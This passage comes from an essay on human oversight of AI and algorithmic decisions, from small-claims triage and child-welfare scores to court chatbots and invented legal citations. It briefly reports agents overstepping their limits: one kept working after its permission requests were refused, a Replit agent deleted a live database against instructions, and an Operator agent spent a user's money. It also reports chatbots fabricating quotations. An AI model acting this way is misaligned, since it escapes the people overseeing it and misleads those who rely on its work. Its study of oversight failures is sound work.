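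People can also check a lot and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Although the researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

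In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than rely on the checks, but in 23 of these the extra work was generic, such as running the supplied example again. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this at once, but running the supplied example might not have. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

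The "passed" message looked the same whether the code was right or subtly wrong, and people seem to have taken it to mean more than it did. An officer could also take "draft ready" to mean that somebody has compared the draft with the evidence. But the size of the problem in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment depends heavily on which faults they chose, because participants fixed 8 per cent of the faults in one task and 75 per cent in another.

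Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many faults participants fixed, although skill in the programming language did. But experience may change how people supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for anything unusual instead of approving each routine action. This can work only if they are watching and can interrupt in time, which the officer who went home on Friday could not do.

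### What people think they have delegated

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents. In 261 of them, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. In 60, people could see a problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 54 of these the agent was highly autonomous. Like accident reports, publicised incidents can't show how common such failures are.

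A journalist made a mistake much like the officer's when he asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. He thought he was using something like an "advise" mode, but the agent could also spend his money, and it bought a dozen eggs for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that if the agent had only been able to report what it found, the same request would have produced a list. They conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on its configuration.

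Even a person who has chosen the mode may be unsure whether it is still in force. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was using an agent in a mode where it was supposed to ask permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or got around the refusals.

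In the survey, 73 per cent of respondents believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but almost half the interviewees described partial or no understanding. This is weak evidence of overconfidence because the two groups were different people who answered in different ways, though it fits the experience of the pilots who were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One interviewee wanted a permanent display on the screen of which permissions were active.

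### Making silence safe

The weekend switch did harm because doing nothing had different effects in draft mode and auto-issue mode. A designer can remove this difference or make it visible. Removing it is more reliable because it works even if nobody looks at the screen. If untouched claims wait in every mode, an officer who is wrong about the mode can delay a claim but can't accidentally issue a ruling by leaving it untouched.

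The service should therefore never rule against a party by default. In a dispute between two people, nearly every ruling goes against at least one of them, so this excludes almost all rulings that would take effect because the officer hasn't acted. The software could still take steps that harm neither side, such as reminding the officer, telling the parties about a delay or passing the claim to a colleague.

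With fewer modes, people also have fewer differences to remember. If each of the five settings listed above had two options and managers could change them separately, the software would have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The small-claims service could manage with two modes, "advise" and "draft". "Approve" would still have a different effect in each, so it would be better to label the buttons "save recommendation" and "send ruling to both parties".

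Any modes that remain should always be visible. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend a constant display of the current mode, clear notice of any change, and an explanation of what would cause the next one. They based these recommendations on a review of 120 articles and on feedback from practitioners, and they say the recommendations still need testing in practice.

The display should also show the default outcome for each claim. "If you do nothing, this ruling will go out on Sunday at 5 pm" is more useful than "auto-issue", because an officer can understand it without knowing what the modes do. But a display is a poor substitute for a safe default, because the message could have appeared only after the officer went home, and pilots miss many mode changes that happen right in front of them.

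For the same reason, a new mode should not apply to a claim until the responsible officer has acknowledged the change. A claim she opened in draft mode would stay in draft mode until then, however large the backlog grew. Staff should also be told about a new threshold or model version before it takes effect, and each file should record which threshold and version the software used. These notices have to be rare, or officers will click through them as programmers do with permission requests.

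*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an AI system not be someone who benefits when its output is approved. By the same reasoning, a manager who is judged on clearing the backlog should not be able to switch the system to automatic rulings without someone else's approval.

Finally, limits on what the software may do have to be technically enforced. A drafting tool that must not issue rulings, for example, should have no means of sending them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to change nothing. They argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions.

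### What it costs to let cases wait

If the service gives up auto-issue mode and the two officers stay away for four weeks, the backlog grows by 320 claims, to 450. At the normal rate of 40 decisions a day, a new claim then waits about 11 working days instead of three. The delay continues after the officers return, because five officers can only keep up with new claims. Reducing the backlog requires paid overtime or extra staff.

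Waiting also favours a respondent who owes money over a claimant who needs it. A claimant whose legal time limit expires in the queue may lose as surely as if the software had rejected the claim. Flagged claims should therefore get a named officer and a deadline. But if the 450 waiting claims are typical, about two are urgent ones that the software did not flag, and these would wait with the rest.

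There is also a serious argument that asking a person achieves little. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it produced about 25 per cent more code changes. The company has an interest in this result and compared auto mode with reviewers who approve almost everything, but some offices may have similar reviewers. If the small-claims officers changed only one draft in a hundred, holding back the 210 rulings would have prevented about two that they disagreed with, rather than 21, and every party would have waited longer.

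This argument is stronger for steps that are easy to reverse. A programmer can usually restore earlier code within minutes, whereas the claimant with the £600 deposit has to realise that the ruling is wrong, find out how to challenge it and do so in time. A service could reasonably let software send receipts, request missing documents and propose hearing dates without waiting for an officer, because a person can easily correct most mistakes in these steps. If there is a long backlog of rulings, it would be better to find more officers or warn the parties than to let the software decide.

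## What a triage system keeps out of the reviewer's sight

A triage system also decides which claims an officer sees at all. However carefully officers review the draft rulings they are given, they can't correct mistakes in files that nobody opens.

### What perfect review leaves behind

Suppose the staff at the small-claims service review the 925 flagged claims perfectly, so that they help all 450 urgent claimants and dismiss all 475 false alarms. They have still not reached any of the 50 urgent claims among the 9,075 unflagged ones. If s is the share of urgent claims that the software flags, and r is the share of those that reviewers recognise, then the share of urgent claimants who get help is

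s × r

With s at 0.9 and r at 0.8, the service helps 72 per cent of them, or 360 people. Better training could raise r to 1 and help another 90 people, but it could not take the service past 90 per cent. To do better, the service has to flag more claims or open some that the software did not flag.

Lowering the threshold flags more claims. The table compares the current threshold with a lower one and with a higher one that a manager might choose to save staff time. All the numbers are invented.

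| Threshold | Flagged claims | Urgent claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Urgent claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 600 | 350 | 58% | 150 |
| Current | 925 | 450 | 49% | 50 |
| Lower | 1,905 | 480 | 25% | 20 |

Moving from the current threshold to the lower one flags 980 more claims, 30 of them urgent, so staff read about 33 extra claims for each urgent one, compared with about 180 if they opened unflagged claims at random. At £5 a check, and if reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the urgent claims they open, helping each additional claimant costs about £204. This is good value even if a missed urgent claim costs the claimant only £1,000. Lowering the threshold further would probably find fewer urgent claims per extra check, and flagging all 10,000 claims would make the software pointless.

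The calculation assumes that staff read flagged claims as carefully as before, although three flags in four would now be wrong. If the extra false alarms made them overlook one in sixteen of the urgent claims they would otherwise have recognised, the gain would disappear. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how a judge might respond to a risk score. In one model, the judge has limited capacity and follows the score less as high-risk predictions become more frequent. In another, the judge trusts the score less after seeing more errors. Both are plausible models rather than measurements, and the small-claims service can't learn from them how many flags its own staff can take seriously.

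### Why the record looks better than the software

Suppose the service learns that a claim was urgent only when somebody opens it. Its records then contain 450 urgent claims, all of them flagged, so a manager would calculate a detection rate of 100 per cent. The true rate is 90 per cent, because the software missed another 50. If an update made it miss 200 instead, the manager would count 300 flagged out of 300, still 100 per cent. The recorded number of urgent claims would have fallen by a third, but the manager might think that fewer had come in that year.

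Complaints would make the recorded detection rate slightly more accurate. If ten of the 50 claimants complained, and someone traced each complaint to the triage system, the rate would fall to 98 per cent.

False alarms, by contrast, are all recorded, because staff open every flagged claim. This gives a manager a reason to raise the threshold. Raising it cuts the number of flags by about a third and increases the share that are correct from 49 to 58 per cent. Every figure the manager can see improves or stays the same, but the number of urgent claims missed triples. If the supplier then retrains the software on these records and treats unopened claims as not urgent, the missed claims become mislabelled training examples.

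Successful help can distort the record in the opposite direction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that police data usually omit what the police did, so a case they made safe looks as if it had always been low risk. Similarly, an urgent claim that an officer handles in time ends like an ordinary one, so an analyst who looked only at outcomes could count the flag as a false alarm. The service would therefore have to record why a claim was urgent and what staff did about it, as well as open a sample of unflagged claims.

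### A caller with ten days left

Law firms have begun to use software to screen people who ask for help. In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, a blog post from a New Zealand consultancy, Strydom (2026) imagines a caller who lost their job 80 days ago. Employees in New Zealand have 90 days to raise most grievances of this kind. The firm's intake assistant classifies the caller as "not a fit" and ends the enquiry without any lawyer seeing it. Ten days later the time limit expires, and the caller can then proceed only if the employer consents or the employment authority gives permission.

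The vendor of one such assistant claimed that it applied a firm's criteria without deciding whether anyone had a legal case. Strydom replies that screening someone out is that decision, made earlier and less visibly. This is a little overstated. A firm can turn away a strong case because it is busy or doesn't do employment law. But the caller may not know that, and may take the refusal as a verdict on their rights. A refusal that mentioned the 90-day limit and advised calling another lawyer the same day would do much less harm.

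Strydom also proposes that certain triggers, such as a mention of dismissal or a deadline, should send the enquiry to a person, and that the tool should not control these triggers. This is hard if the tool has to recognise that "they let me go in July" describes a dismissal. It would be more reliable to ask every caller when the problem happened and to pass every enquiry near a time limit to a person, regardless of the other criteria. The small-claims service could apply the same rule to its claimants, although some won't know the relevant date or will mention it only in an attachment.

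### Child-welfare workers with wrong scores

A software fault at a child-welfare office showed what people can do about a system's mistakes when they do see every case. Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. The tool scores reports that state law lets the county either investigate or dismiss, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The score runs from 1 to 20 and is based on hundreds of items of public data about the family. If the estimated risk that a court will remove a child from home is high enough, the screen shows "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

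For some time after the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of this information, so some scores were wrong, most of them only slightly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law.

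Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among calls whose correct score was in the "mandatory" range. They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. These additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county later offered services in more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent for the others.

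Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled "mandatory" and 57 per cent of the calls that should not have had that label. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this, and some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

Workers could have produced these results without noticing an error. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. Giving that information some weight would have led them to investigate more of the underrated calls, even if they believed every score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the data behind the score, which implies that they did not discover it.

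The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and the researchers wondered whether later recruits would do as well. That question matters more now, because nobody who joined the hotline in the past ten years has done the job without the tool. The study was retrospective, so it could not show which of these conditions helped. Because nobody investigates dismissed calls, it also could not show how many of them concerned children in danger.

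The most important detail for a triage system is that every call reached a worker. Workers investigated around 30 per cent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. If the county had let the software dismiss those calls, no worker could have disagreed. The study is therefore good evidence for having a person look at each case with independent information, but it does not support having staff open only the cases the software flags.

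The researchers reported that the county had fixed the database fault. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as in use and says it supports professional judgement rather than replacing it.

### Risk ratings in Spanish police stations

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the level determines what protection the woman gets. By January 2025 the police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report carried in The Star, gives a figure of more than 100,000 active cases in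 November 2024 and says the system rated about 85 per cent of the women as facing little risk.

An officer deals with each woman at the start, as in Allegheny County, but the rating then affects when the police next look at her case. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that an officer follows up a "medium" case within 30 days and a "high" one within a week. In January 2025, the software rated a woman in Benalmádena who had reported her ex-partner as medium risk. About three weeks later, before the follow-up, she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested the ex-partner. Nobody can know whether a visit in the first week would have saved her, but a rating that is too low delays the contact that might reveal the mistake.

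Officers can raise the level, but they reportedly keep the automatic result about 95 per cent of the time. The evidence for this figure is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. The New York Times presents it as a finding of its own investigation, and it also appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm auditor Eticas. But the BBC and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both attribute it to a 2014 study, so the reports may not reflect independent measurements, and the figure may be more than a decade old.

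*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says that in most cases officers trusted the score despite warning signs, and calls this automation bias. The 95 per cent figure can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how often there were warning signs. The current rules also let officers raise a rating but not lower it. An officer who thinks a rating is too high has to leave it alone, and anyone counting changes will record this as agreement.

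The New York Times found that dozens of women whom the system had rated at no risk or low risk were later murdered. Some of those ratings were probably serious mistakes. But when a system places tens of thousands of women in its lowest categories, some may be killed even if its estimates are accurate on average. To judge the ratings, an outsider would need to know what happened to women at every risk level and what protection each received.

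The ministry has not made that possible. It turned down Eticas's offer of a free internal audit, and Eticas examined the system from outside instead. In a newspaper article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the ministry objected that the result rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments. The criticism of the sample is fair, but the ministry holds the data that would settle the question. Its head of gender violence research told the BBC that an external audit might compromise the women's security.

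Reviewers also never see the cases that nobody reported to the police. According to another text in the AI Incident Database, only one in four of these homicides follows a police report, so in most of them officers had no rating to correct.

The ministry's revised system, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The new rules abolish the category "no appreciable risk", partly because some women in it later suffered serious assaults. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme. Officers must try to check their information against several sources and leave as few questions as possible marked "not known", and they take the final decision. The software does not adjust itself as cases accumulate. Dropping a falsely reassuring label seems sensible, but the women who would have received it will be safer only if the police also contact them sooner or give them more help.

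### Following advice selectively

Even a reviewer who often disagrees with a system may not be correcting its mistakes. In one pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence, and it was no stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice.

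Judging a hypothetical teacher on a screen is very different from making a real decision, and officials may behave differently from other participants. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool added to racial disparities or varied with how poor the family's neighbourhood was. But an average can hide this kind of difference. If officers at the small-claims service changed 15 per cent of the recommendations against one group of claimants and 5 per cent of those against an equally large group, the overall figure would be an unremarkable 10 per cent.

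### What a low override rate can mean

Organisations often judge human oversight by the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers change. Suppose reviewers change 50 recommendations in every 1,000, the same rate as in the Spanish figure. At least three different situations would produce this number:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
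|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 250 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Accurate system, poor reviewers | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

In general, if e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers change, and f is the share of right ones that they change, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

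The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, and how often they override correct recommendations. An organisation that knows only the override rate can't separate these three. To do so, it needs to establish the right answer for a random sample of recommendations, including ones that reviewers accepted.

Agreement is not the same as deference either. Raji and Liu point out that people often agree with a recommendation because they would have reached the same decision anyway. If a is the share of cases where that is so, and j is the chance that the reviewer gives way in the remaining cases, then

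agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × j

Two reviewers can both agree with a system 95 per cent of the time but defer to it at different rates. One might independently agree in 90 per cent of cases and defer in half of the rest, while the other might independently agree in only half of cases and defer in 90 per cent of the rest. An organisation could tell them apart by asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the recommendation. Raji and Liu suggest that people who see a recommendation only some of the time may pay less attention to it, for the sake of consistency, so this test may mislead slightly.

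Reviewers may also agree because they have little choice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A low override rate could have come from advisers who noticed mistakes and left them alone. To find out, an organisation would have to ask its staff, preferably in confidence, whether they had ever wanted to change a recommendation but decided not to.

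A triage system's override rate also depends on what counts as a recommendation. If the small-claims staff review all 925 flags perfectly, they reject 475, an override rate of 51 per cent. If a manager treats leaving a claim unflagged as a recommendation too, the same 475 rejections are divided by all 10,000 claims, and the rate is 4.75 per cent. The 50 missed claims add no overrides to either calculation, because nobody opened them.

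## What happens when courts and lawyers rely on AI

Researchers in Los Angeles independently determined the right answers for a sample of court cases of a type that usually has no opposing side to point out mistakes.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in the creditor's favour without a contest. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, 6 per cent of defendants respond. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of roughly 55 pages.

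Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Three law students independently checked each case, taking about 14 minutes on average, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. They found that the court should have denied judgment in 4 per cent of the cases because of defects such as a claim filed too late. It should have reduced the amount in 10 per cent and required the creditor to amend its papers first in 32 per cent.

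The students sometimes disagreed, so a few of these answers may be wrong. Because there were only 188 cases, the true share of judgments that the court should have refused could plausibly be between about 2 and 8 per cent. Even so, the court's checks evidently caught very little. The researchers sampled more than 90 cases from all requests. Six had defects that should have barred judgment, but the court had rejected none of the sample on these grounds.

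The researchers then built an assistant to help with the review. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the evidence. In a trial, the researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with a ten-minute limit per case.

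Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with about 88 per cent for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also took 25.9 per cent less time, at about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Accuracy improved most clearly when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the debtor's last payment. The comparison uses 204 reviews from each group, but 66 students with 12 cases each would have produced nearly 800 in total. The paper does not seem to explain the difference.

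A student could have reached an accuracy of 94 per cent without finding a single defect. Each group made 1,428 judgements (204 reviews of seven requirements), and only 89 of these concerned a requirement that the case failed. Ticking "satisfied" every time would therefore have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The program in the small-claims example that never flagged anything has the same problem.

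It is therefore more useful to separate the two kinds of mistake. These figures are worked out from the rounded results in the paper, so the second row is approximate:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 143 | 76 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer wrong objections, and the rest from catching more defects. The unaided students objected too often, whereas the court hardly objected at all, so its staff have little to gain from help in avoiding wrong objections. They might gain more than the students did from help in finding defects, because they have four minutes per case and the students had ten, but the trial can't show whether they would.

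Six of the eight extra defects that students caught with the assistant were requests for more than the creditor had asked for in its original complaint. Worledge and colleagues say that this increase came from only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same ones. Students with the assistant caught fewer problems with the debtor's address, 12 out of 19 compared with 13 without it. A difference of one is no evidence that the assistant made them worse at this, but with so few defects the trial could easily have missed a real decline.

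The scoring also affects the comparison. When a student ran out of time, the website recorded every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Most requirements were satisfied, so this was usually the right answer, but any defect the student had not reached counted as a miss. Unaided students worked more slowly, so they probably ran out of time more often. If they did, the rule made the assistant look less helpful for overall accuracy than it was, and more helpful for catching defects.

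The researchers also looked for over-reliance, which they defined as following a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. They found some for most of the requirements, but students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost through over-reliance. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant would have done alone on six of the seven requirements, though this could be due to chance, and slightly worse on the other.

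These students used an unfamiliar tool for one afternoon, just after learning what to look for. In the gauge-watching experiments, poor monitoring took time to appear. An attorney who has seen the assistant get thousands of requirements right may check its citations less often. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and are planning a year-long study with the court.

### A chatbot for Pakistan's judges

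Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a much larger trial with judges doing their real jobs. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
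|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | 56 | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law | – | – |

The last two columns give the average difference from the group without access, after adjustment for the judges' characteristics.

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, with practical exercises. It taught judges to verify sources and warned them about invented citations. These judges used JudgeGPT more than those who took the general course. They more often asked it to improve or summarise text and less often asked it open legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. In about a fifth of all prompts, judges still asked the chatbot to do substantive work with little guidance, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order, though they may reject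 its output.

Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that training changed how judges used the tool. The evidence that JudgeGPT helped them resolve more cases is weaker. Courts record resolved cases by district rather than by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received access and targeted training by early 2024. They estimate that courts in the median district, where this share was about 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024, equal to 6.3 per cent of the average district's annual total of about 29,200.

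This estimate seems too large for the tool alone to explain. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved roughly 32 per cent more cases than they otherwise would have. Yet judges with targeted training logged in only about one and a half times a week over their first 40 weeks. They may have passed on what they learned to colleagues. Courts may also have improved for other reasons in districts where more judges volunteered, since the share of trained judges depended on who volunteered as well as on the random assignment. The researchers found no sign that these districts differed beforehand, but they had only one year of records after the training.

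The district comparison also covers only judges who had both JudgeGPT and the targeted training. It can't show how many of the extra cases, if any, resulted from the training rather than from access to the chatbot.

### What appeals and good writing can reveal

Judges could also resolve more cases by accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them. Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs of lower quality in appeals and in the judges' writing, and found none.

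Appeals fell in districts with more trained judges, but by less than 1 per cent of the average rate of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The fall loses statistical significance under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. Data on how often higher courts reversed the decisions would be more informative, but they were not yet available and may take years to emerge.

Appeals reveal over-reliance only if the losing party notices the mistake, thinks it worth contesting and can afford to appeal. If reliance on JudgeGPT made one more decision in every 100 wrong, and one in 100 of the people affected appealed, appeals would rise by 0.1 per 1,000 decisions, which is much too small a change for this study to detect. If the chatbot also made judgments more persuasive, some people might accept wrong decisions they would otherwise have challenged.

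The researchers assessed the writing by having a language model compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the training. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for judges without access. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared a sample of the same pairs and agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The model therefore seems to have measured something that lawyers recognise as quality. But the estimate is imprecise, and the judges themselves had submitted the opinions as part of the course.

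The quality of a judge's writing is a poor test of over-reliance on AI, because a judge who signs a chatbot's draft without reading it may well produce clearer prose than before. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, similarly said that filings from people without lawyers had become better written but contained more fictitious references, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

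Unlike the Los Angeles trial, the Pakistani trial had no decisions with known right answers, so we can't use it to measure how often judges followed bad advice.

### Judges with pretrial risk scores

Courts in the United States were using algorithmic advice long before chatbots. Some judges see a score that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of such a score in a real court, testing the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin.

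Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and summarise the trial's results. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and decisions matched the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when the score was available. But the score did not significantly change how often decisions were too strict for people who would not have reoffended, or too lenient for people who did. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

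The 70 per cent is a rate of agreement, so it includes cases where the decision would have been the same without the score. The null result is also less general than the review's reference to "judges" suggests. Raji and Liu point out that only one judge took part, and that this judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The judge may therefore have paid less attention to the score, or may have noticed which kinds of people get high scores and applied that knowledge to the odd-numbered cases. Either would make the score's effect look smaller than if the judge had seen it in every case.

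Simulations had suggested that algorithms could achieve much more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a more sophisticated algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. That estimate assumed that the algorithm would decide instead of the judges. In practice, judges often depart from an algorithm's advice, sometimes rightly. A later analysis of the Wisconsin data found that following the score's recommendations alone would have led to more misclassifications than the judge's unaided decisions.

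Whether overriding the algorithm helps depends on who does it and why. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups would have looked like active overseers in a count of overrides.

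Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk scores. They cite a study in Virginia in which an algorithm's sentencing recommendations lost influence over time, whereas growing complacency would presumably have given them more. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that judges will defer to machines. But a judge who receives a risk score still has to work out and write down the reasons for a decision, and a chatbot can supply those too. Judges may therefore find it harder to resist a chatbot's finished draft than a risk score.

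### How many judges use AI

In *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, Thomsen (2026) reports that over 60 per cent of US federal judges surveyed had used AI in their judicial work at least once, and that 22.4 per cent used it weekly or daily. Judges and their staff used it mostly for legal research. Only 4.5 per cent (about five judges) said they used it to "inform decisions", and 1.8 per cent (about two) to "make decisions".

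Researchers sent the survey to 500 randomly chosen judges, and 112 replied. The true share who had ever used AI could be anywhere from about 14 per cent, if none of the other judges had, to about 91 per cent, if all of them had. It is probably near the middle, but the survey alone can't establish this. Judges may also not know what their staff do. About 61 per cent of respondents had not been offered any training in AI or did not know whether they had, which is discouraging given how much training changed judges' habits in Pakistan.

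Some judges use AI even without an official tool. In the Pakistani trial, 55 per cent of the judges in the group without JudgeGPT described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, and detection software classified about 15 per cent of the text in that group's opinions as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes and people interpret "frequent" differently, but a court that has not bought any AI shouldn't assume its judges work without it.

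### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite judgments that don't exist, or attribute quotations to judgments that don't contain them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has been collecting court documents that mention such errors since April 2023. By June 2026 he had 1,600 examples from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026). *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) reports that a public database, apparently Charlotin's, contained more than 2,000 decisions by late October.

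Many of these errors come from people without lawyers. In Canada, a separate count had reached 284 decisions by early November 2026. Lexum, a legal information company, found that 83 per cent of the Canadian decisions it examined involved people representing themselves. These people often have no access to a legal database, so they are harder to blame for not checking than lawyers are.

A lawyer in Louisiana used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. He was relying on the chatbot to fix its own work, whereas the clerk's check had been independent of it. The judge found seven more quotations that were either missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000.

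### Judgments that cite the wrong law

Judges and their staff have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, the judges said that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in the other had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said that the drafts had gone out before their usual review, which included checking citations.

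The cause of the errors is less certain in the South African case FJL v TGO. Divorced parents disagreed about whether their two children should stay at an expensive private school, and an acting judge in Johannesburg ruled that the children should stay while the father pursued an appeal. The father challenged this ruling, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers filed a list of errors in the acting judge's citations. A court researcher and a senior librarian confirmed the errors.

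The appeal judgment of 31 July 2026 refers to 11 discrepancies, but its table has 12 numbered entries. Eight are wrong or conflicting citations of real cases, and three are misattributed or altered quotations. The other is "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", a nonexistent case that the acting judge cited in five paragraphs. The mother's junior counsel had not supplied any of these references, although the acting judge's text sometimes attributed them to her.

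All three appeal judges upheld the ruling. Wright (2026), in *FJL v TGO*, wrote for himself and one colleague that the order was correct and that he saw no need to discuss AI. The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the Lubbe case, but a report in allAfrica's *South Africa* quotes her: "I make no finding on whether AI was used". She referred the matter for investigation to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers.

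FJL v TGO is therefore not a proven case of a judge relying on AI. Most of the 12 entries could have come from people miscopying citations or confusing cases with similar names. The case is still good evidence that checking failed, because anyone who tried to look up the Lubbe case would have found nothing to read, whether a person or an AI had invented it.

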